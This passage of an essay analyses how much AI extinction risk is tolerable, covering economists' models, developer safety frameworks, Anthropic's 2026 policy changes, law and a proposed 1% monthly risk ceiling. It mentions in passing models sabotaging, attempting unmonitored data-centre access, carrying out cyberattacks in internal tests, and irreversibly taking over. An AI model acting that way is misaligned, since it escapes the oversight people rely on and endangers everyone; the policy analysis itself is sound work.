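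|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0999 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |

The expected losses add up to about 0.1 with the thin tail, and the worst cases add little to that total. With the fat tail, each further row adds another 0.1, so the total grows without limit.

Weitzman expected fat tails because scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. The true spread may be wider than it looks, so they should give extreme outcomes more probability than a bell curve does. He applied this argument to how far the Earth will warm as carbon dioxide accumulates. Instead of recommending infinite spending, he proposed a ceiling on the loss, similar to a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, and warned that the analysis would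 then depend largely on where the economist set the ceiling.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the infinite result holds only if welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and the probability of near-zero consumption shrinks slowly enough. People whose welfare behaved this way would give up almost everything they own to remove a vanishingly small chance of destitution, which real people don't do. Governments can also learn and change course. In Nordhaus's own climate model, a catastrophe required a combination of strong warming, steeply rising damage and a failure to respond.

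Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the choice of welfare function. The loss from extinction has a ceiling, because people cannot lose more than their lives, and any finite value per life gives a finite total. But Weitzman's warning about the ceiling still holds, because Johnson's figures for the end of the world range from zero to septillions of dollars.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

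AI could bring much larger benefits than a collider. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what chance of extinction would be worth accepting if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, measured by the coefficient of risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, welfare is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same welfare, while at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

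In Jones's simplest model, running the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. He values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption, so the 1% risk is at first equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people grow richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption, and they should stop running the AI when it reaches ten times a year's consumption. With logarithmic welfare that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches 33%. At γ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% accumulated risk, and at γ = 3 after less than two and a half years, with a 2% risk.

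If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice changes from a 40-year boom to not running the AI at all, even with logarithmic welfare, because the higher risk costs 12% of consumption from the start.

A second model has a single gamble at the outset. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
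|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

(In later talks, Jones gives the limit as "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, which matches the paper only at 3.)

The middle column shows a surprisingly low acceptable risk, even for infinite wealth, because at γ = 2 Jones's figures give a year of life a welfare of 7 − 1/*c*. That is 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Someone offered a jump from 6 to 7 should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which reduces the acceptable risk to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

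Extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. After discounting, the longer life is worth a third more than the shorter one, so it is worth accepting a 25% chance of death to get it. That accounts for nearly all of the risk in the last column at γ = 3.

The 25% figure assumes that people must take the risk now or never. Jones acknowledges that waiting might be better if safety research can reduce the risk. With his discount and death rates, and counting longer lives as the only benefit, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to below about 6.7%. A developer could therefore accept his argument about longer lives and still have good reason to wait.

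The benefits may also come later than the danger. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will stay slow until AI can do nearly every task in a chain of work, but that damage to a single link can be very costly. An AI that excels only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it raised growth to 10%.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

In his 2025 paper on spending, Jones assumes that AI will arrive in any case and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in the face of a death rate of roughly 0.3%. He gives the chance of extinction as

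δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*)

where

- *x* is what each person spends on safety, and *N* is the number of people, so *Nx* is total spending;
- δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything;
- φ is the share of that risk that money can remove;
- α is how quickly spending removes it.

The first term is the risk that remains no matter how much people spend. The second term shrinks as spending rises, but each additional dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

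In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and the danger comes once, after ten years. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. He values a life at $10 million and gives future generations no weight.

With these numbers, he found that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Since nobody knows the true values, he also ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for each, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the initial risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

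Society should spend nothing, in this model, if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones gives an approximate test:

ξ × *T* × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger comes, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. Spending would not be worthwhile if the initial risk were 0.1%, or if money were only a fifth as effective.

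These results look too high even on Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income over the whole ten years but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of a life tenfold. If both are measured in years, *T* drops out of the test and the baseline result is 0.3, so society should spend nothing. Most of the simulations would also give zero.

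The same correction gives 15.8% for an initial risk of 10% instead of 1%. Some experts fear a risk that large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

A simpler calculation supports a smaller budget. In an October 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) called spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, easy to justify. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the spending breaks even by lowering each person's chance of dying by 1 in 34,000. If the risk is 1%, that means eliminating only 0.3% of that risk. The baseline assumption about effectiveness implies a reduction of about 0.12%, so the first $100 billion would have to be about two and a half times as effective as assumed to break even.

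Nobody knows whether such spending would reduce the risk, and Jones ended a July 2025 talk by asking what evidence there is that it does. His formula assumes that results improve smoothly with money. Research might instead achieve almost nothing until a breakthrough, or a few cheap precautions might remove most of the risk that money can remove. In the second case, a modest budget would be an excellent investment, but most of a huge budget would be wasted.

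Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures in which AI takes over major decisions, some prosperous and some ending in extinction, either at once or later. With realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might decline to build such AI unless the chance could be cut to zero. The hope of abundance outweighs the danger only if welfare can rise without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. Growiec and Prettner infer that the world invests far too little in safety research, but this follows only if more research would reduce the risk.

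*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned AI would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. The same doubt applies to all these models. If some misaligned systems would leave people unharmed, the chance of extinction is lower than the chance of misalignment, and analysts should not use one figure for the other.

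### From small risks to large ones

A value of life estimated from small risks overstates what people would pay to avoid large ones, because few could afford the resulting sums. The spending model partly accounts for this by treating each further dollar given up as a greater loss when people have less left. In the baseline case, a straight-line approximation gives spending of 40% of GDP, compared with 15.8% for the full solution.

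Asking what people would accept in compensation gives the opposite result. Someone might take $1,000 to bear a 1 in 10,000 risk of death but, as Posner noted, refuse any sum to bear a 1 in 2 risk. The two measures are often treated as the same for small risks, but they can differ enormously for large ones. What people would pay is the natural measure for a danger nobody causes, such as an asteroid. But a company that builds a dangerous AI imposes the risk on others, who could reasonably say that they should not have to pay to avoid it. On that view, the usual $10 million per life is too low for large risks from AI.

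### Counting people who do not yet exist

Giving weight to future generations usually strengthens the case for caution. If Jones counts one future generation the size of today's population, his baseline spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In his growth model, if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future generations get more weight.

But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight has the opposite effect, and a planner in Jones's model would accept a 91% chance of extinction. Longer lives make the population permanently larger, and with almost no discounting the extra people outweigh nearly any risk of extinction. Accepting such a high chance of killing everyone alive, for the chance of a larger future population, is a good reason to distrust the planner's decision rule. Jones notes that the model also treats the certain death of 10%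 of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, though many people think extinction is worse.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments could justify spending far more than they do, even without counting future generations. Counting the vast number of future people would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which voters in a democracy would not accept. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts only the value of present citizens' lives. For example, a programme that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 340,000 lives in the United States, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each.

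This approach avoids the dispute over future people, but it still needs evidence that a programme would achieve the 0.1 points. It also leaves out the roughly 96% of people alive today who are not American, so a government that uses it will reject some safeguards whose benefits to those people would easily justify the cost.

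## From 2023: limits on catastrophic risk proposed and adopted for AI developers

AI companies began writing their own limits on catastrophic risk while economists were still working out how much extinction risk humanity should accept. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks as its models improved. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. They could base these thresholds on risk estimates or model capabilities, and most chose capabilities.

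### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds, and each calls for stronger safeguards. The last column of the table lists what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to show at each threshold.

| Threshold | What the AI can do | What a developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
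| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a weapons team would otherwise need | The same for well-funded groups |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Replace all of a company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Neither powerful states nor the company's own staff can use the AI to cause a catastrophe, and it is unlikely to cause one by itself |

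Anthropic's own promises are narrower. At the first threshold, for example, it promises to keep filters that detect weapons requests, pay people who find ways around them, and guard against theft of the model.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and its efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the total gain would be ninefold, and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

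The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two capability levels. A model with "high" capability needed safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needed them during development. OpenAI stated that it wanted to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it did not state how improbable that harm had to be. For its *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, Google DeepMind considered ways a model could cause severe harm and looked for the minimum ability each would require. Once a model had that ability, the company had to approve a written safety case before releasing the model.

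These thresholds give engineers something to test, but a dangerous ability causes harm only if someone with access to the model wants to misuse it and other defences fail. Two equally capable models can therefore pose very different risks.

### The case for stating the risk itself

Koessler and colleagues made the first detailed case for risk thresholds in AI. They wanted companies to decide how much risk was too much, then work out which abilities would raise a model's risk above that limit. For instance, a company might decide how far a release may raise the chance that a terrorist group acquires a biological weapon. It would then use a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm, to work out how capable the AI model could be before it needed stronger safeguards.

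A company has to decide what a limit covers before it can choose the number. American rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, almost the same as the sum of the old limits. An AI company that set separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would have to make each one stricter than a single limit on all three. The company also has to choose the period the limit covers. Twelve months fits the way companies plan, but would leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop.

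Koessler and colleagues found that regulators choose the level of risk by looking at risks that people already accept, comparing costs and benefits, or copying another industry, which most seem to have done. Copying works tolerably for individual risk, where a limit of one in a million per year is common, but limits for large accidents vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the frequency regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI company that wanted to copy an established limit could therefore choose one 100,000 times as strict as another.

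Shipping regulators tried the third method. They calculated how many deaths aviation causes per unit of economic benefit, measured by airline revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, because a company might earn little from a scientific discovery that helps everyone.

Koessler and colleagues argued for risk thresholds but advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for the time being, because tests of ability were much more reliable than estimates of risk. They wrote that a risk threshold should "inform" decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded it might have to run more tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. They also thought regulators had more right than companies to set the threshold.

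This advice is reasonable given the quality of the estimates, but it leaves companies much of the discretion that a limit is meant to remove. A company could find that a model exceeds its risk threshold and release it anyway, because it values the benefits or distrusts the estimate. The threshold would still help if the company had to publish the estimate and explain why it released the model.

### From a tolerated risk to a test score

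*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to turn a tolerated level of risk into two measurable limits. One applies to the model's abilities, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. The other applies to the safeguards, such as the share of dangerous requests they stop. If a model goes over the first limit, the safeguards must meet the second.

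Suppose a company will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model enables a major attack on a power grid. It expects 20 serious attempts a year, and experts judge that a model with a certain hacking score would give each attempt a 1 in 100 chance of success. Without safeguards, the company should expect 20 × 1/100 = 0.2 successful attacks a year, so its safeguards must stop 99.5% of the attempts. If the next model raises the chance of success to 1 in 10, the safeguards must stop 99.95%.

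Any two of the three quantities determine the third. Campos and colleagues point out that, in practice, developers have few safeguards against the worst dangers, so the main thing they can control is how capable their models are. A company whose safeguards can't reach the required level must pause development.

Linking a test score to a chance of harm is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The answer depends on the experts' judgement, so it has the weaknesses of AI risk estimates described earlier, but other experts can dispute it one step at a time.

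Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model was acceptable if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. At just under that rate, a model that receives 100 such requests a year would answer four or five, and one that receives a million would answer almost 50,000. Judging whether 1 in 20 is strict enough therefore requires knowing how many people are asking and what they could do with the answers.

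As an illustration, Campos and colleagues give a tolerance of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A real limit at that level would allow such damage about once a decade, so a regulator would first have to decide whether "damage" meant a brief local power cut or a month without electricity.

### Risk compared with what?

For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer a limit on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Criminals already carried out cyberattacks without AI, for example, so it would be odd to hold an AI company responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues insist on measuring the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

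The baseline for measuring a model's added risk could be a world without AI, a world with the models already on sale, or a world that includes models competitors are about to release. The choice can determine whether a model meets a limit. Suppose a company's limit allows each new model to raise the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 compared with existing models. A model that adds exactly that much risk can be released, and it then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. After ten such releases, the risk has risen by about 1 percentage point, though every model met the limit.

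Competition causes a similar problem. Suppose three companies are racing to build a system, and there is a 10% chance that any system of this kind will be impossible to control, whoever builds it. Each company can truthfully argue that its marginal risk is zero because the other two will build the system anyway, yet humanity faces a 10% risk. If each company's system instead had an independent 10% chance of disaster, the total risk would be 27%, and each company would add 8.1 percentage points.

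Koessler and colleagues foresaw that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expected their competitors to do the same. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a danger that would exist without the AI industry, but it is much less suitable for one the industry creates, because the baseline then consists of other companies creating the same danger.

### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

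Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on risk tolerance, because the companies tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Most companies scored near zero on searching for dangers they had not already thought of. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing, without making clear who would decide. Several also measured their risk against that of competitors.

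Companies could raise their scores by adopting each other's practices. One that matched the best in the group on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. However, the best practices in analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a tolerance, would together score only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Companies have no established method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, whereas they can copy governance structures such as audit committees from banking.

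The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. The graders also took their criteria from the framework by Campos, Papadatos and their colleagues, and several people worked on both papers. A company that thought numerical tolerances were a mistake would score badly because it disagreed with that framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies on a wider range of practices. In its July 2025 index, no company received better than a D for its planning against existential risk.

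### Anthropic's retreat from an unconditional pause

Anthropic, the company with the highest score, rewrote its policy in February 2026. Until then, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it could not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant change so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

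Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, its term for models that cross the automated research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic must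 then delay until its own safety is at least as good. Neither commitment applies if one competitor is close behind and careless about safety.

Anthropic can still pause at other times, and added a sentence to that effect in April. It must also publish a report on its risks every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it goes ahead mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to describe the competition and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must then approve the report.

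In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Earlier versions of the policy allowed changes, including in response to less careful competitors, so rewriting it did not break Anthropic's own rules. But people had relied on the commitments because they were supposed to hold even when keeping them became difficult. The old policy set a limit without giving a number, while the new one sets a limit only under certain conditions.

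Anthropic publishes risk ratings, but its policy does not name a rating at which it would have to stop. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the August increase from "very low" to "low" followed security incidents that included cyberattacks by three of Anthropic's models during internal tests.

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

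On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated research threshold. It wrote that it based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain about this.

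Deciding based on forecasts is sensible here, because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research that doubled it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors.

Earlier evidence had already put Anthropic close to the threshold. In August, the company had estimated that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that the figures in the unredacted report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said the company might already have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking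 it had not.

Anthropic's difficulty in defining a threshold for automated research weakens the main argument for preferring capability thresholds over risk thresholds, which is that companies can measure abilities more reliably than risks. That may be true of a test of chemistry knowledge. For automated research, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like. It rewrote the definition in April and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

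Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as ambitious security projects, recording all critical AI development work, and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It does not require the company to stop.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company was evidently willing to give up some revenue for safety. But outsiders can't tell what would satisfy it, so they won't be able to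 judge in January whether it has kept to its own standard. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current.

### What European and Californian law require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs must set its own criteria in advance for deciding whether each major risk is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and the company may add estimates of risk. It must leave a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

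California's SB-53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but gives no maximum frequency. A company therefore cannot tell from the law whether a 1 in 100 chance of such an event is too high. Large developers must publish a framework that covers both internal use and public release of their models. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer commitments, which are harder to violate.

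California's law and Anthropic's policy also use "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. Anthropic reserves the word for threats to humanity's existence or to global stability, and addresses California's definition in separate documents. Under Anthropic's definition, a company could rate its catastrophic risk as low while expecting a billion-dollar cyberattack every few years.

### Other industries' limits applied to everyone on Earth

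Since neither the companies nor the lawmakers have chosen a number, one might borrow one. HSE's societal criterion of 1 in 5,000 per year applies to accidents that kill 50 people, and eight billion is 160 million times as many. At a slope of −1 on an F–N curve, the limit for killing everyone is

1/5,000 ÷ 160,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion per year

which is roughly 1 in a trillion. At a slope of −2, the division by 160 million happens twice, and the limit is about 8 in 10²¹ per year. The next table adds the FAA's limit and some limits on individual risk, which apply directly to an event that kills everyone.

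| Borrowed rule | Limit on killing everyone, per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's highest tolerable risk to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| FAA's limit for one kind of catastrophic failure, in continuous operation | 1 in 114,000 | 70,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| NRC's goal for early deaths near a reactor | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
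| HSE's societal criterion, slope −1 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| HSE's societal criterion, slope −2 | 8 in 10²¹ | less than a billionth |

The first and fifth rows both come from HSE and differ by a factor of 80 million. HSE could use both rules without contradiction because no plant it regulates can kill more than a small part of the population. The individual limit protects the people closest to a plant, and the societal criterion limits how many of them the plant can put at risk. When an event would kill everyone, both rules apply to it and set incompatible limits.

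HSE based its societal criterion on the refineries and fuel stores at Canvey Island, where an accident might have killed dozens or hundreds of people. The country would have survived to rescue the injured, compensate families and tighten the rules, so the case provides no evidence of what people would accept from an accident with no survivors. The choice of slope makes only a modest difference to the limit near 50 deaths, but changes the limit for extinction 160-million-fold.

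The very small limits are also impractical. No developer could show that it met a limit of 1 in 800 billion, because its safety argument would be far more likely than that to contain a mistake. Such a limit would in effect ban any AI that could conceivably cause extinction. There are respectable arguments for a ban, but its supporters should make them openly instead of deriving a ban from the example of a fuel depot in Essex.

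### One per cent a month

In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, discussed a rule that would require each American AI company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk in advance, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

The group chose its inputs for illustration and called itself highly uncertain about them. They are:

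- 18 months, at full speed, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything
- a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over during a full-speed transition
- a 40% chance under regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China
- three leading companies

The essay doesn't give the steps between these figures and 1%, but they are easy to reconstruct. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk *r*, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴. Setting this equal to 60% gives

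*r* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) = 0.94% per month

At full speed, with a 25% chance of getting through, *r* would be 2.5%. The proposed ceiling would therefore cut each company's monthly risk by just over 60%.

The calculation works only if the transition still takes 18 months, but the rule is meant to slow it down. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about a year by acting alone. If the transition took 30 months and three companies used their full allowance every month, the total risk would be 60% instead of 42%. To keep the total at 40%, the ceiling would have to fall to 0.57% a month. A monthly limit therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, because the risk allowed in the extra months can cancel out the safety gained by slowing down.

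AI Futures Project itself compares the ceiling with the FAA's limit and calls the ceiling "enormously high". A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the one in a billion that the FAA allows for each kind of failure. One AI company at the ceiling would be about 140 times as likely to cause a disaster in a given hour as a whole aircraft with a hundred kinds of failure, each at the FAA's limit. The aircraft disaster would kill a few hundred people, whereas the AI disaster would permanently disempower humanity and might kill everyone.

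The group chose such a high figure because even 1% may be extremely hard to achieve. AI would be improving so fast that a company would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a far more capable model than expected, or a model caught trying to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. The assessors would also have to believe the company would follow those plans. The target is the lowest risk the group thinks the United States could reach alone while China continues developing AI, and the government could tighten it if China adopted similar rules.

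The 1% is an estimate of what is achievable, not a judgement of what is acceptable. A nuclear regulator would refuse a licence if the safest possible design had a 40% chance of disaster. AI Futures Project does not think refusal by one country would remove the danger from AI, and it would prefer an international agreement. Given its estimates, the rule is still worth having, because 40% is much better than 75%.

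The same rule would have no effect with other estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI models estimated a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity in the next 12 months. A company at the ceiling would run an 11.4% risk in a year, more than 1,000 times that estimate. The two forecasts are for different events and different stages of AI development, but the gap shows that the rule's effect would depend heavily on who chose the assessors.

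### Stricter limits, looser limits or none

The loosest borrowed limit in the table is hard to defend as a lasting standard. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, about two-thirds as many as die on the world's roads. Most of the people exposed have not agreed to the risk and have no vote in the country where the company is based. Airlines and reactor operators also became safer by studying their accidents, which would be impossible after an accident that killed everyone. These are good reasons to set the limit well below 1 in 10,000, but they do not establish how far below.

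The best case for a looser limit is that AI could make people much richer and healthier. In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2, faster growth justified a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%, or 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Spread across three companies over 18 months, 4.9% is about 0.09% per company per month, roughly a tenth of the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1%. If all three companies ran at that ceiling, their combined risk would exceed even 29%. The benefits can therefore justify much more risk than an aviation regulator would allow, but not as much as 1% a month.

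Companies rely more on the argument about rivals, which doesn't depend on benefits. It holds only if others would go ahead anyway and the company's participation reduces the total risk. The second condition is harder to establish, because a new competitor may make the others hurry. A company that profits from taking part should not be the judge of either condition. Anthropic's requirement for approval by its board and trust is only a partial answer, since both belong to the company's own structure. The argument is also weaker for governments. The American government can restrain all American developers at once, so only foreign rivals remain as a reason for a looser limit.

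Some people would rather not set a numerical limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems. That is a good objection to treating a forecast as inevitable. But a nuclear reactor's risk also depends on how engineers build and run it, which is why regulators limit that risk.

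A more serious objection is that a numerical estimate can be manipulated or misused. AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure risk assessors, and warns that a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. A rule about how a company uses its computers would be easier to check. To make manipulation harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a danger into steps, such as designing, obtaining and releasing a biological weapon, and having a different person estimate each one. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust their estimate to produce a desired total.

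Rough estimates can also show that a company has exceeded a limit, even when they are too rough to show that it has complied. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and assessors put a company's risk at 1% a month. The company would still be over the limit if they had overestimated its risk a thousandfold. But if they had put the risk at 1 in 20,000 per year, half the limit, the company would be over the limit if they had underestimated its risk by a factor of three.

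## From 2023: how much an AI developer should spend to lower the risk

A company that stays within a risk limit still has to decide which further safeguards to buy. The safeguard in the opening example costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a million deaths, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It prevents 50 expected deaths a year, a benefit of $500 million at $10 million per death. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to $5 billion a year on it.

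If the disaster would instead kill all eight billion people, much smaller reductions in risk are worth paying for. Lowering the yearly chance by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths, worth $80 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion that counted only its own loss would pay just $1 million for that reduction.

### Why the company's figure is so much smaller

| Safeguard | Worth to everyone | Worth to the company | Ratio |
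|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of a million deaths by 1 in 20,000 | $500 million | $50 million | 10 |
| Cuts the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million | $80 billion | $1 million | 80,000 |

The ratio is the total loss divided by the value of the company. A million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, and eight billion are a loss of $80 quadrillion, but the company can't lose more than its $1 trillion value. Its own incentive to reduce the risk is therefore furthest below what is needed for the worst disasters. The people who run the company would die too, but this hardly changes the result, because a one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth $50,000 in total to 5,000 employees.

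The $80 billion is more than people would pay, because it applies an American value of life to the whole world. It amounts to $10 from every person alive. Most Americans could easily afford that, but someone living on $3 a day would give up more than three days' income. The average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American average. If the amount people would pay to avoid a small risk rises in proportion to income, the safeguard is worth about $13 billion, still 13,000 times what the company would pay.

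The same correction matters more for the first safeguard. If the million victims were spread evenly around the world, its benefit would fall from $500 million to about $83 million, and even a disproportion factor of 10 would not justify the $1 billion cost.

Whether to make this correction depends on who creates the risk. A poor country that spends its own money as if each life were worth $10 million will miss cheaper ways to save lives. That reason for the correction doesn't apply to a company that endangers poor people, and the company should not spend less on safety because its victims could not afford their own protection. Using one value for everybody is reasonable in the company's case, but it is a moral choice rather than a measurement of what people would pay.

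### Liability, insurance and regulation
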